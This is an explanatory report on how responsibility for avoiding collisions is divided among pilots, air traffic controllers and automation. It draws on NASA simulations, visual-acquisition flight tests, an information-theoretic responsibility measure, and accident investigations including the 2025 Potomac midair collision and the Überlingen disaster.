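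| Shared separation, level 2 | Crews | Manoeuvre without telling the controller | May warn; cannot take an aircraft back |

Each run lasted 100 minutes and contained 16 planned conflicts between pairs of aircraft on converging paths. Three of the 16 involved the 747.

Pilots thought both shared conditions were safer than current operations and liked level 2 best, but controllers thought both conditions compromised safety. Each group favoured the conditions that gave it more control, which may explain part of the disagreement.

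Controllers reported the highest mental and overall workload at level 1, where crews were responsible at first but controllers still had to watch, warn and decide when to take back responsibility for an aircraft. Expert observers also rated controllers' physical workload highest at this level. The ratings that controllers entered every five minutes differed much less across conditions. Pilots' workload was low throughout, with overall ratings averaging 1.0 out of 5 under current operations, 1.8 at level 1 and 1.5 at level 2.

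Controllers rated their own awareness as high in every condition, while pilots thought level 2 was best for maintaining theirs. These self-reports are weak measures, because someone who has failed to notice an aircraft doesn't know to give a lower rating.

The 747 crews never broke the minimum separation. In 26 of the 27 flight segments with the display, they identified the conflicting aircraft before any alert, on average within about two minutes of its appearance. But the conflicts all came from roughly the same angle and place, and the pilots noticed the pattern. The crews' first manoeuvre wasn't always enough. In four of the nine segments at level 1, the display gave an alert after the crew had started to manoeuvre.

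Controllers preferred to resolve conflicts earlier than pilots did, and tended to cancel free flight when they thought the pilots were delaying. They cancelled it in five of the nine level 1 segments with the 747, and for 12 of the 39 conflicts between scripted aircraft. The controllers' software predicted conflicts further ahead than the cockpit display did, so a crew still waiting to see how a conflict developed may have seemed slow to the controllers.

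At level 2, two pairs of scripted aircraft came too close. One pair passed 4.87 miles apart at the same altitude, and the other 4 miles apart with 900 feet between them. This happened because the staff flying them mistakenly entered one command late and started one descent that was not in the script. Videotapes confirmed that the controllers saw both violations coming, but they were not allowed to intervene in this condition.

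DiMeo and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two violations and shared separation. The mistakes were accidents of the simulation, but they created an unplanned test of what happens when an operator errs and an overseer has the information but not the authority to act on it. In the other three conditions, the controllers could have stepped in.

Three of the 12 controllers said they had been confused about who held the duty. Pilots reported almost no confusion, but they estimated spending about two-thirds of their time monitoring the traffic display, and nearly all worried that this was too much.

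The simulation used realistic equipment, but the scenarios left out severe weather and emergencies and included few climbing or descending aircraft. Controllers rated the simulation's overall realism 3 out of 5. The researchers ran no statistical tests on the pilots' results because only three crews took part. Most of the other aircraft resolved their conflicts according to a script, so the experiment can't establish how real crews would behave if they flew all the aircraft, or how often they would collide.

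### Taking away the duty or taking away the alerts

A later NASA simulation varied who was responsible for avoiding conflicts and whether pilots had conflict alerts. Eight airline pilots flew simulated arrivals into Louisville, Kentucky, while avoiding storms and keeping a set distance behind another aircraft. Two retired controllers managed the sectors, with three times the normal traffic. The results appear in *Impact of Conflict Avoidance Responsibility Allocation on Pilot Workload* (Ligda, Dao and colleagues), *Conflict Resolution Automation and Pilot Situation Awareness* (Dao, Brandt and colleagues) and *Pilot and Controller Workload and Situation Awareness with Three Traffic Management Concepts* (Vu, Strybel and colleagues).

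| | Pilots hold most of the duty | Controllers hold most of it | Automation holds most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who resolves conflicts | Pilots 75%, controllers 25% | Controllers 75%, automation 25% | Automation 75%, controllers 25% |
| Do pilots have conflict alerts? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pilots' workload during the flight (1 to 5) | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| Pilots' workload in the descent (1 to 5) | 1.74 | 1.61 | 2.26 |
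| Time pilots took to answer awareness questions | 13.7 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 16.8 seconds |
| Correct answers | 84% | 81% | 79% |

Ligda and colleagues found that pilots' workload on most measures was lowest when they had both alerts and the duty to avoid traffic, and highest when they had neither. They had expected pilots to work hardest when they had the duty. Among pilots with alerts, having the duty made little difference to workload. Among pilots without the duty, workload in the descent was higher without alerts. Ligda and colleagues concluded that pilots' effort went mainly into finding out what the traffic was doing, and less into the responsibility for avoiding it.

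The evidence for this is weak. Workload ratings differed significantly between arrangements only for the descent, where the significant difference was between the controller and automation arrangements. Most ratings were 1 or 2, which left little room for differences. The pilots also flew each arrangement on its own day, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the change.

More important, no arrangement gave pilots the duty without alerts, which would have been the closest case to a pilot who must stay clear of another aircraft just by looking out of the window. Dwyer and Landry (2009), in *Separation Assurance and Collision Avoidance Concepts*, a review written before these results, judged that crews could not take on more of the duty without automation because their workload would be excessive. They also predicted a large increase in pilot workload even with automation, which did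 not appear in the simulation.

### Whether holding the duty raised awareness

Dao and colleagues measured awareness by asking the pilots a question every three minutes, such as how many aircraft would come within 10 miles and 2,000 feet during the next five minutes. The pilots could consult their displays, so answering quickly meant that they already knew the answer or knew where to look. The analysis covers seven pilots because one did not follow the procedure.

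Pilots answered about three seconds faster when they held the duty than when automation did, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Their accuracy did not differ significantly. But only the pilots with the duty had alerts, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the duty. Comparing the first two columns is fairer, because pilots had alerts in both. The difference there was about two seconds, and Dao and colleagues do not report it as significant. Pilots without alerts may also have spent some of the extra time working out what the alerts would have shown.

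Greater awareness did not lead to better separation. According to Vu and colleagues, the pilots' aircraft lost the required separation more often when the pilots were responsible for it than under either of the other arrangements. Across all three arrangements, each of these aircraft lost separation about once every two runs. The controllers' sectors likewise had the most losses when the controllers had the most conflicts to resolve. The pilots were new to the job and the traffic was extreme, and with only two controllers, Vu and colleagues ran no statistical tests on these comparisons. At the least, quick answers to questions about traffic are a poor substitute for measuring whether aircraft stay apart.

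The simulation also tested controllers as a backup for pilots and automation. The controllers' screens dimmed aircraft that others were managing, unless one came into conflict with one of the controller's own. When the automation could not resolve a conflict in time, the pilot called the controller for help, and the controller sometimes couldn't find the aircraft soon enough. Unlike the controllers in the earlier experiment, who saw violations coming but had no authority to stop them, these controllers had the authority but sometimes lost track of the aircraft.

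Pilots may not have realised how little the controllers backing them up knew. In a questionnaire covering 16 pilots and four controllers from both weeks of the study, the controllers rated their own awareness of what the pilots were doing at 2.5 out of 5 in every arrangement. The pilots rated the controllers' awareness at 2.94 when pilots held the duty and 3.59 when automation did.

Dwyer and Landry had warned against this kind of backup. If automation takes over because there is too much traffic for a person to handle, that person stops following the individual aircraft and can't simply take the traffic back when the automation fails.

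### How often pilots see other aircraft

Pilots in both simulations watched traffic on a screen. In visual separation, a pilot must find the other aircraft by eye, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory measured how well pilots do this in real flights.

*Unalerted Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition* (Andrews, 1991) describes tests with 24 private and commercial pilots of light aircraft. Each flew a 45-minute trip with a safety pilot, believing the study was about workload. A twin-engined Cessna intercepted each flight up to three times, passing 500 feet above or below. Nobody told the pilots to expect it, and only two realised, after the third pass, that it was part of the test.

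The pilots saw the Cessna in 36 of 64 encounters, or 56%. When they saw it, the median distance was 0.99 nautical miles, or about 15 seconds away at the tests' typical closing speed of 240 knots. In the published list of encounters, the pilot saw the Cessna from a mile or more in about 20 of the 64.

The main difficulty in spotting other aircraft is looking at the right part of the sky, not poor eyesight. In *Modeling of Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition*, Andrews explains that an aircraft on a collision course is usually well above the smallest size the eye can resolve before the pilot finds it. Pilots describe traffic as suddenly popping up out of the sky, although it has been visible for some time.

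The model he fitted to the flights reflects this. At any moment, a searching pilot's chance of spotting the target in the next second is approximately

λ = β × (A / r²) × e^(−2.996 r/R).

- A is the area of the target as the pilot sees it, and r is its distance, so A/r² is its apparent size.
- R is the visibility. The exponential term reduces the chance as haze weakens the target's contrast.
- β measures how effectively the pilot searches, and only flight tests can supply it.

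For pilots without an alert, β was about 17,000 per steradian per second (a steradian is a unit of apparent area). At that rate, a pilot has about a 3.2% chance each second of spotting a target of 70 square feet a mile away in very clear air. That chance quadruples when the distance halves, so pilots tend to see traffic late.

An alert makes a pilot's visual search much more effective. Andrews (1984), in *Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition Performance with TCAS II*, analysed 66 encounters in which the collision-avoidance system showed the pilot the other aircraft's range, direction and relative height about 40 seconds before the closest approach. The median sighting distance was 1.4 miles. When Andrews later fitted his model to data from the alerted flights, β came to 140,000, which means that one second of search with an alert was about as effective as eight seconds without one.

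The next table gives the model's probability that one pilot has seen a 70-square-foot target in 20-mile visibility. The last column combines the two values of β and assumes an alert 40 seconds before collision.

| Closing speed | No alert, 18 seconds before collision | No alert, 12 seconds before | With alert, 12 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 knots | 69% | 85% | over 99% |
| 240 knots | 20% | 33% | about 95% |
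| 360 knots | 7% | 14% | about 68% |

Andrews found no definitive data on how long a pilot needs to react and avoid a collision, though a safety study of the collision-avoidance system had assumed 15 seconds. If that figure is right, an unalerted pilot closing at 240 knots would see the other aircraft too late in most encounters. In the model, even an alerted pilot has less than a 40% chance of seeing it in time in some cases, such as when a small aircraft approaches head-on.

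A newer flight campaign suggests that experience affects how pilots search. *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), from ASSURE, an FAA-funded university research alliance, tested 137 pilots with eye-tracking glasses. Less experienced pilots often confined their search to a narrow range of angles, while more experienced ones scanned much more of the view. The FAA had not reviewed the findings when ASSURE updated them in October 2025.

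ASSURE ran one set of encounter simulations with a β of 2,859, about a sixth of Andrews's value. If the two scales are the same, the 33% in the table would fall to about 6%. The newer tests included helicopters, small drones and aircraft being overtaken, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean pilots have become worse at looking for other aircraft.

### Can a pilot do what visual separation asks?

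The 56% doesn't apply directly to visual separation, because the controller first tells the pilot where the other aircraft is. That message should work somewhat like an alert, though probably less effectively than a cockpit display, since a direction such as "two o'clock" covers 30 degrees of sky. Precision seems to matter. Andrews estimated β at 90,000 for an earlier alerting system and 130,000 for the newer one, and attributed the improvement to more accurate bearings. Neither set of flights measured how well pilots search after a radio call.

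Failing to find the traffic is also relatively harmless in visual separation, because the controller then remains responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. The Lincoln Laboratory tests did not measure the dangerous mistakes, which are following the wrong aircraft and losing sight of the right one. The tests took place in daylight and recorded when the pilot first saw an intercepting aircraft that the test team was tracking.

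In at least six of the 66 alerted encounters, the pilot was climbing in response to a resolution advisory when the other aircraft passed out of view beneath the nose, before the pilot had spotted it. An instruction that increases the distance between two aircraft can also stop a pilot from seeing the other one, which is a good reason not to rely on the pilot's eyes alone.

The flight tests support giving a pilot this duty when the controller has pointed out the traffic accurately, the closing speed is moderate and few other aircraft could be confused with it. They give much weaker support to the US rule that every pilot must watch for aircraft nobody has mentioned. Pilots searching without an alert failed to see the other aircraft in nearly half the test encounters.

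### When only one party can see the other

See-and-avoid normally gives each of two pilots a chance to prevent a collision. Suppose each has a 33% chance of seeing the other 12 seconds before impact, as in the table. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one pilot sees the other is 55% (1 − 0.67²). Andrews also assumes independence for two pilots in one cockpit when he adds their values of β.

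Small drones disrupt this arrangement because the pilot of another aircraft usually can't see them. ASSURE simulated thousands of encounters, comparing cases where only one aircraft took avoiding action with cases where both did. It argues that a small drone's detection system must do at least as well alone as two ordinary pilots do together. In the example above, the drone would need to detect the other aircraft 55% of the time. If it only matched one pilot's 33%, the encounter would be less safe than it is now.

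The benefit of shared avoidance depends on both parties having a real chance to detect the danger and on their failures being at least partly independent. Haze hides each aircraft from the other, so two pilots may fail to see each other in the same encounter. The pilots also need to manoeuvre compatibly, since two aircraft that turn the same way can remain on a collision course. Two pilots who see each other at the last moment have nothing like a resolution advisory to coordinate their manoeuvres.

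Computer simulations can cover far more encounters than flight tests, but their results depend on their inputs. If the simulated pilots search better or react faster than real ones, shared avoidance will look safer than it is. For example, a simulation that assumes a pilot can see a practically invisible drone would count a second safeguard that doesn't exist.

### Measuring what the human contributes

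The ResQu model of Douer and Meyer puts a number on the difference between holding a duty and affecting the outcome. It measures the share of the outcome that cannot be predicted from what the automation did:

responsibility = H(Z | A) / H(Z).

Here Z is the final action, A is everything the automation contributed, and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before A is known, and H(Z | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The result ranges from 0, when the automation fully determines the action, to 1, when knowing A doesn't help to predict the action.

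Suppose a collision alarm recommends a turn in half of all encounters, and the crew always does what it recommends. The crew's action has 1 bit of entropy before the alarm, like a coin toss, and none after it. The crew's responsibility is therefore 0/1, or zero, although the crew flew every turn and could have refused.

Now suppose the crew looks outside and departs from the recommendation one time in ten, whichever way it goes. The remaining entropy is

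−(0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9) = 0.47 bits,

so the crew's responsibility is 47%. It is much higher than 10% because even an occasional departure makes the action considerably harder to predict.

A high score does not show good judgment, because a crew that ignored one alarm in ten at random would also score 47%. A score of zero can be the right result, since pilots are supposed to follow resolution advisories and a crew that always did so would score zero. The measure is more useful for checking a claim that a human provides an independent safeguard. If the human's score is close to zero, the automation provides almost all of the safeguard.

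The measure also averages over many events, so a supervisor who accepts 9,999 recommendations and stops the one that would have caused a disaster may score near zero.

### How responsible people think the operator was

Douer and Meyer later had people sort items into two categories in laboratory experiments, with the help of automated systems of varying accuracy. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much the participants actually contributed and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were poor at the task but had a very accurate system. They overrode it too often, taking on more responsibility than was good for the result.

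In another of their experiments, one person did the task with an automated aid while a second person watched. The two mostly agreed about how much the human had contributed. But the people doing the task tended to attribute bad outcomes more to the system than to their own limitations, and the observers gave too little weight to the system's capability. A manager reviewing an accident could make the observers' mistake and blame an operator for trusting a system that was usually right.

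In these experiments, people made simple, repeated decisions with an aid whose accuracy stayed the same, and mistakes harmed nobody. Researchers could therefore compare people's feelings with a calculated score, but the experiments left out professional training, legal liability and the few seconds a pilot has to choose. They can show that people misjudge an operator's contribution in a laboratory, but not how large the error would be after a real collision.

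## What accident investigations found about divided duties

Unlike simulator researchers, who choose which conflicts to create, accident investigators work backwards from one real failure, often second by second, using radar data and cockpit recordings. Their reports show what each party knew, or could have known, when the duty to keep a safety margin was not met.

### The collision over the Potomac

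A US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport at 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and can recommend changes but can't order them.

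The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), gives a detailed timeline. The helicopter was following the river south on a charted helicopter route. An instructor was evaluating another pilot on flying with night vision goggles, and a crew chief sat behind them. PSA Airlines was flying the jet, American Airlines flight 5342, from Wichita with 64 people aboard.

One tower controller was handling both the airplanes and the helicopters, on separate radio frequencies. Every crew could hear the controller, but the helicopter and airplane crews couldn't hear each other's replies.

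The jet was approaching runway 1, the main runway, from the south. About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, which would leave a gap for a departure. The captain told his first officer, "I really don't want to", but the crew accepted. The jet had to swing out to the right and turn back left across the helicopter route.

| Time before collision | Controller | Helicopter crew |
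|---|---|---|
| 1 min 57 s | Tells the helicopter about a CRJ (the jet's type) south of the Wilson Bridge, circling to runway 33 | Do not hear "circling" because of poor reception. The instructor reports the traffic in sight and asks for visual separation, which the controller approves |
| 26 s | Conflict alert starts | |
| 20 s | Asks whether the helicopter has the CRJ in sight | |
| 17 s | Tells the helicopter to pass behind the CRJ | Miss most of this because one of the pilots presses a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds |
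| 15 s | Approves visual separation again | The instructor says he has the aircraft in sight and asks for visual separation again |
| 6 s | | The instructor tells the pilot to come left, adding "I think that's why he's asking" |

The helicopter crew took on the duty in the first exchange, while the two aircraft were still 6.5 nautical miles apart. Without visual separation, the controller would have had to keep them at least a mile and a half apart or 500 feet apart vertically. Visual separation has no minimum distance, so after the handover no one had a required distance to compare with the actual one.

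The controller never told the jet's crew about the helicopter. He later said he had meant to, but other tasks came first. The crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact and pulled the nose up.

### What the helicopter crew could see

Five airplanes were approaching from the south when the instructor first reported the traffic in sight, according to the NTSB analysis that Chairwoman Homendy gave Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The airplanes were about 3, 7.5, 11, 15 and 20 miles away, and flight 5342 was the second nearest. From the helicopter, they would have looked like a tight cluster of lights near the horizon.

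Night vision goggles let a pilot see airplane lights from far away, but they don't show which airplane is closest. An Army instructor testified that the brightest light doesn't always belong to the nearest airplane. NTSB investigators who tried the goggles from a rooftop near the helicopter's position also found it hard to tell which of several airplanes was closest to the bridge.

The helicopter's instructor answered the controller almost immediately, but the NTSB concluded that he hadn't positively identified flight 5342 and had probably picked out the wrong airplane. The evidence is indirect. He had discussed other traffic with the pilot at length earlier in the flight but never pointed this airplane out to her. Another Army instructor admitted that he sometimes reported distant traffic in sight before he had seen it. The NTSB thought the instructor on the accident flight probably had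 the same habit, which is plausible but impossible to confirm.

The jet then moved away from where the instructor was probably looking. In the last 30 seconds, its lights would have been in the helicopter's centre windshield, to the left of his seat and outside the view through his goggles when he looked straight ahead. Because the two aircraft were on a collision course, the jet also barely appeared to move against the city lights. Only 5 to 7% of northbound arrivals in the previous year had landed on runway 33, and some Army pilots had never encountered one of these arrivals on that route. His instruction to come left makes sense if he thought the controller was worried about traffic for runway 1, which would have been on his right.

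The crew also had wrong information about their height. The published maximum on that stretch was 200 feet, but the helicopter was at about 278 feet when it hit the jet. Its altimeters probably read about 100 feet low, because several small errors, each within its permitted tolerance, had added up. So the pilots believed they were under the limit. A helicopter at exactly 200 feet over the east bank would still have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent path to runway 33.

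The operator, then, was on the spot but knew less than the overseer about the one airplane that mattered.

### What the controller's display showed

The controller's radar display showed both aircraft, and its software detected the conflict 26 seconds before the collision. It sounded a tone, flashed "CA" beside each aircraft and added the pair to a list on the screen. The controller responded about six seconds later, after finishing an exchange with another helicopter.

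The alert did not indicate how serious the conflict was. Three algorithms could trigger it, some by predicting flight paths and others from the aircraft's current positions, but the controller got the same signal from all of them. The tone was also familiar, audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the accident, though a single alert sometimes sounded behind more than one transmission. Controllers told investigators that alerts often went off for aircraft already moving away from each other.

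The NTSB's analysis cites a 2007 study in which Allendoerfer and colleagues examined 607 conflict alerts at 22 air traffic facilities and estimated that 81 to 87% were nuisance alerts. In 67% of the cases where controllers acted on a conflict, they had acted before the alert came on. An experienced controller therefore has good reason to treat an alert as probably unimportant, and the rare serious alert looks like the others.

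This controller did treat it as a problem. He told investigators that the helicopter was "way closer" to the jet than it should have been. But he asked the helicopter crew whether they had the CRJ in sight without telling them where it was. The pilot could have said yes while watching the wrong airplane, and the controller's screen already showed better evidence that something was wrong.

The FAA's procedure called for a safety alert giving the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, a turn, climb or descent to make immediately. The NTSB concluded that a standard alert to either crew could have allowed them to avoid the collision. But an alert 20 seconds before impact would have left barely more than the 15 seconds that an earlier safety study allowed for a pilot to react and get clear.

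His workload helps explain the choice. In the last two minutes, he and the crews exchanged 29 transmissions, and the number of aircraft on his frequencies rose to 12. Asking a question took less thought than working out a direction, a distance and a manoeuvre. The tower had enough staff for a second controller to handle the helicopters, but the supervisor had kept the two jobs combined. The NTSB found that the supervisor was probably less alert after more than two hours in that role without a required break.

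About 19 seconds before impact, the jet's crew also received a warning, when their collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic". It gave no instruction to climb or descend, because it suppresses such instructions, known as resolution advisories, below 900 feet during a descent. PSA trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic warning alone. The crew could also hear the controller tell the helicopter to pass behind the jet and then approve visual separation. If they were listening, this may have reassured them that somebody else was dealing with the conflict.

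### Why the board cited "overreliance on visual separation"

The NTSB listed several causes, beginning with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and its failure to review the route or act on warnings. The board then cited the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation in order to promote efficient traffic flow". It also named the helicopter crew's ineffective use of visual separation, the tower team's loss of awareness under a high workload, and the Army's failure to tell its pilots about altimeter errors.

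The word "overreliance" refers to a routine, developed over years, in which controllers at the airport used visual separation as their main way of keeping helicopters and airplanes apart in good weather. With standard separation, they would often have had to hold helicopters or send airliners around for another approach, and the airport had little room for delay. The tower had asked for arriving airplanes to be at least four miles apart that evening, but nine of the 16 arrivals before the accident were closer than that. In 2023, the controllers who fed traffic to the airport asked for a lower arrival rate. According to a tower manager, district management called the request "too political".

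Controllers therefore tried to arrange visual separation early, while the aircraft were still far apart. Helicopter pilots knew that asking for it was the quickest way through the airspace. In November 2024, FAA evaluators heard a controller tell airliner crews that helicopter pilots had them in sight before those pilots had reported it.

By then, the call "traffic in sight" had become much less informative. Like a request from Tong's warehouse robot, it is informative only if pilots don't make it every time. If they make it whether or not they have found the right airplane, the controller learns almost nothing from it, but it still transfers the duty to the pilots.

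The second misunderstanding concerned the route itself. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed thought that staying at or below the published altitudes would keep them clear of airliners, but the FAA had never designed the routes to do that. Its chart labeled the altitudes "maximum" in some places and "recommended" in others, with no warning that they did not provide separation. Two of the four PSA pilots interviewed had never heard of the helicopter routes.

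The NTSB recommended new training on when visual separation is suitable. The FAA went further in 2026 and ended its use between helicopters and airplanes in busy airspace.

### The near misses on record

The FAA was also an overseer, one level above the tower, and it had far more information about the helicopter routes than any crew or controller. Several of its databases contained signs of the danger.

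| Source | Period | Encounters near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 between airplanes and helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 at 1,000 feet or less, including 348 at 500 feet or less |
| Automated risk reports | October 2021 to December 2024 | Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically, 390 times a month on average |
| Resolution advisories picked up on the ground | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles |
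| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters |

(The NTSB also gives monthly averages of 65.6 and 5.6 for the radar encounters. Those figures imply a period of 62 months, but the stated dates cover 86, so the totals are the safer figures.)

Before the accident, the FAA had radar tracks but had not used them to count close encounters or to check how high helicopters were flying. The NTSB later examined about 13 months of tracks for the northern part of Route 4 and found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights had exceeded the maximum altitude at some point.

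Even when the software flagged an event, the reviewers could dismiss it. The software produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the FAA classed none of them as a near mid-air collision. Homendy testified that reviewers made subjective judgments and concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule. That approach was bound to miss much of this risk, because an aircraft under visual separation may pass very close to another without violating any minimum distance rule.

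Controllers at the tower had noticed the problem without the databases. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, in the same area as the later collision, a group of them proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. They proposed this again in later years, but recalled getting no explanation of why it hadn't been acted on. They also suggested marking "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term for places on the ground at airports. FAA rules required an annual review of the route chart, but the agency couldn't produce records of any.

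The Army, by contrast, collected very little safety information. It had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, and the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the previous year. Many helicopters also lack the equipment that gives airline crews resolution advisories, so a helicopter could trigger an advisory in an airliner without its own pilots ever finding out. When one helicopter operator learned that this had been happening, it changed its procedures.

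Some of the encounters in these counts probably involved pilots who could see each other and were passing safely, so the counts don't give the probability of a collision. But they do show that close passes were routine, and that the route's designers could have learned this before the collision. The FAA removed the section of Route 4 near the airport from its charts in March 2025, six weeks after the collision.

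### The dispute over ADS-B In

The NTSB's main proposal for giving crews more information concerns ADS-B. An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its position, and ADS-B In lets a crew receive these broadcasts and see nearby traffic on a display. Since 2020, the FAA has required ADS-B Out on most aircraft in the busiest airspace, with an exemption for sensitive government flights, but it has not required ADS-B In.

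The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommended that the FAA require ADS-B In wherever it requires ADS-B Out, with a display and alerts the crew can hear. It made a similar recommendation for military aircraft.

NTSB simulations suggest how much earlier the crews could have known:

- With an ADS-B alerting system, the jet's crew would have heard "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision. They would have had another alert at 35 seconds.
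- The helicopter pilots carried tablets with an app that could have warned them at 48 seconds. But Army pilots rarely looked at the tablets on these low routes, and their helmets couldn't play the sound.

Both alerts would have given the traffic's position, which was missing from the controller's last question and from the jet's own spoken warning. The crews would have known where to look, but they might still not have seen the other aircraft. The jet's pilots were busy with a demanding turn close to the ground, and the helicopter's lights were hard to distinguish from the city behind it.

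Frequent alerts could also become a problem. Airplanes and helicopters were coming within a mile of each other about 13 times a day near this airport. A system that warned of every such pass might soon have the same problem as the controllers' conflict alert.

Instructing pilots how to avoid a collision could do more than warning them about nearby traffic. The NTSB simulated a newer collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xa, modified to issue these instructions, called resolution advisories, down to 300 feet. The modified version cut the risk of a near mid-air collision in the accident scenario by more than 90%. The standard version would have given a traffic warning about eight seconds earlier than the jet's own system, but no instruction, because it has the same altitude cut-off. Designers set that cut-off high partly to avoid unnecessary advisories near airports. The NTSB has therefore asked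 the FAA to study whether the cut-off can be lowered safely, rather than to lower it immediately.

The helicopter was not broadcasting its position because someone had set up its transponder incorrectly. The NTSB concluded that this did not contribute to the accident, because the controller was already tracking the helicopter by radar and the jet had no ADS-B In equipment to receive a broadcast. The missing broadcast would have mattered more to an aircraft with that equipment, so the board also asked the military to let crews switch their broadcasts on in flight.

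After a 2019 collision between two sightseeing planes in Alaska, the NTSB asked the FAA to require ADS-B In on some commercial flights. The FAA declined in November 2024, two months before the Washington collision, saying the current rules were adequate. At the NTSB's hearing on the Washington accident, an FAA official said the agency supported requiring ADS-B In wherever aircraft must have ADS-B Out.

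That support has not yet produced a rule. *NTSB* (Ryan, 2026), an article on the aviation site AVweb, reported in September that the board considered 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, including the one on ADS-B In. The FAA had not said whether it would pursue a requirement, although it was reviewing helicopter routes in six major cities and had finished reviews in four others.

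Congress could settle the matter by law. In December 2025, the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which included an ADS-B In requirement. In February 2026, the bill failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed in the House, after the Defense Department withdrew its support. House members had proposed a rival bill, the ALERT Act, which the NTSB criticised for falling short of its recommendations.

### TWA 514: a mountain that each side left to the other

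On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 was descending through cloud toward Washington's Dulles airport. A controller cleared it for the approach about 44 miles out without giving it an altitude to maintain. The crew descended to 1,800 feet, the minimum for a later part of the approach, and hit a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

The captain noticed that the chart showed a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet for the area the plane was crossing. But he and the rest of the crew decided that their approach clearance allowed them to descend to a lower altitude. They assumed the controller wouldn't have cleared them if it were unsafe, while the controller expected them to follow the altitudes on the chart.

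Either party could have prevented the accident with information it already had. The NTSB found that unclear procedures had led pilots and controllers to misunderstand each other's responsibilities, and it criticised the FAA for not clearing up this confusion, which it had known about for years. The FAA then changed the rules so that a pilot on an unpublished route must stay at the last assigned altitude until the aircraft reaches a published part of the approach, and the controller must assign an altitude to hold until then.

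Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake, descending too soon on the same approach and narrowly missing the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The case helped persuade the government to set up a confidential system, run by NASA, through which pilots and controllers can report such incidents to the whole industry.

### Avianca 52: a fuel emergency that nobody declared

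On 25 January 1990, Avianca flight 52 was flying from Colombia to New York in bad weather, and controllers kept the Boeing 707 circling for a total of about 77 minutes. The crew knew from the cockpit gauges how much fuel was left. The controllers needed this information too but could not see the gauges.

The first officer told a controller that the flight needed "priority", could hold for only about five more minutes and no longer had enough fuel to reach Boston, its alternate airport. He didn't use the word "emergency". Controllers told the next facility about the five-minute limit but not that the flight could no longer reach Boston, and the controllers there handled the aircraft like any other arrival.

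After the crew abandoned their first attempt to land, the captain told the first officer to declare an emergency. The first officer told the controller only that they were running out of fuel. The controller then proposed a route that would take them about 15 miles out before turning back, and asked if that was all right for their fuel. The first officer answered, "I guess so." The engines stopped a few minutes later, and the aircraft crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people aboard.

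The NTSB blamed the crew for failing to manage their fuel and to communicate the emergency. It also cited the lack of standard, well-understood terms for low fuel. In the off-switch game, a party that can transmit everything it knows can safely hand over the decision. Here the radio worked well enough for the crew to do that, but when the controllers asked a sensible question, the crew's answer hid the urgency.

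### AeroPerú 603: a second reading from the same faulty source

On 2 October 1996, an AeroPerú Boeing 757 took off from Lima at night with tape still over its static ports, the small openings used to measure outside air pressure. Maintenance workers had covered them while cleaning the aircraft. Once the aircraft was over the Pacific, its altitude and speed readings made no sense, and contradictory alarms sounded in the cockpit.

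The crew asked the controller for their altitude, and his screen showed 9,700 feet. That figure came from the aircraft's transponder, which got its data from the same blocked ports, so the controller was repeating the aircraft's own error to its crew. A wing struck the sea, and the aircraft crashed soon afterwards, killing all 70 people aboard.

Peru's investigators attributed the accident mainly to the tape. The accident also shows how an overseer can appear to confirm something without independent evidence. The two matching altitudes seemed to confirm each other, but both came from the same measurement. The ground-proximity warning did have a separate source, a radio altimeter that bounced signals off the surface. It sounded repeatedly, but the crew had already had so many false warnings that they couldn't tell which to believe.

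### Überlingen: an instruction the controller didn't know about

On the night of 1 July 2002, a controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning and the main telephone line. He noticed late that a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany.

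About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued coordinated advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The controller's equipment didn't display these advisories. Hearing no reply from the Tupolev, he repeated his instruction, and its crew kept descending. The 757's crew followed their advisory and also descended. They reported this by radio 13 seconds before impact, but the controller did not take in the message. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

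Controllers in Karlsruhe, in Germany, had seen the conflict developing on their own screens. They tried to telephone Zurich and couldn't get through.

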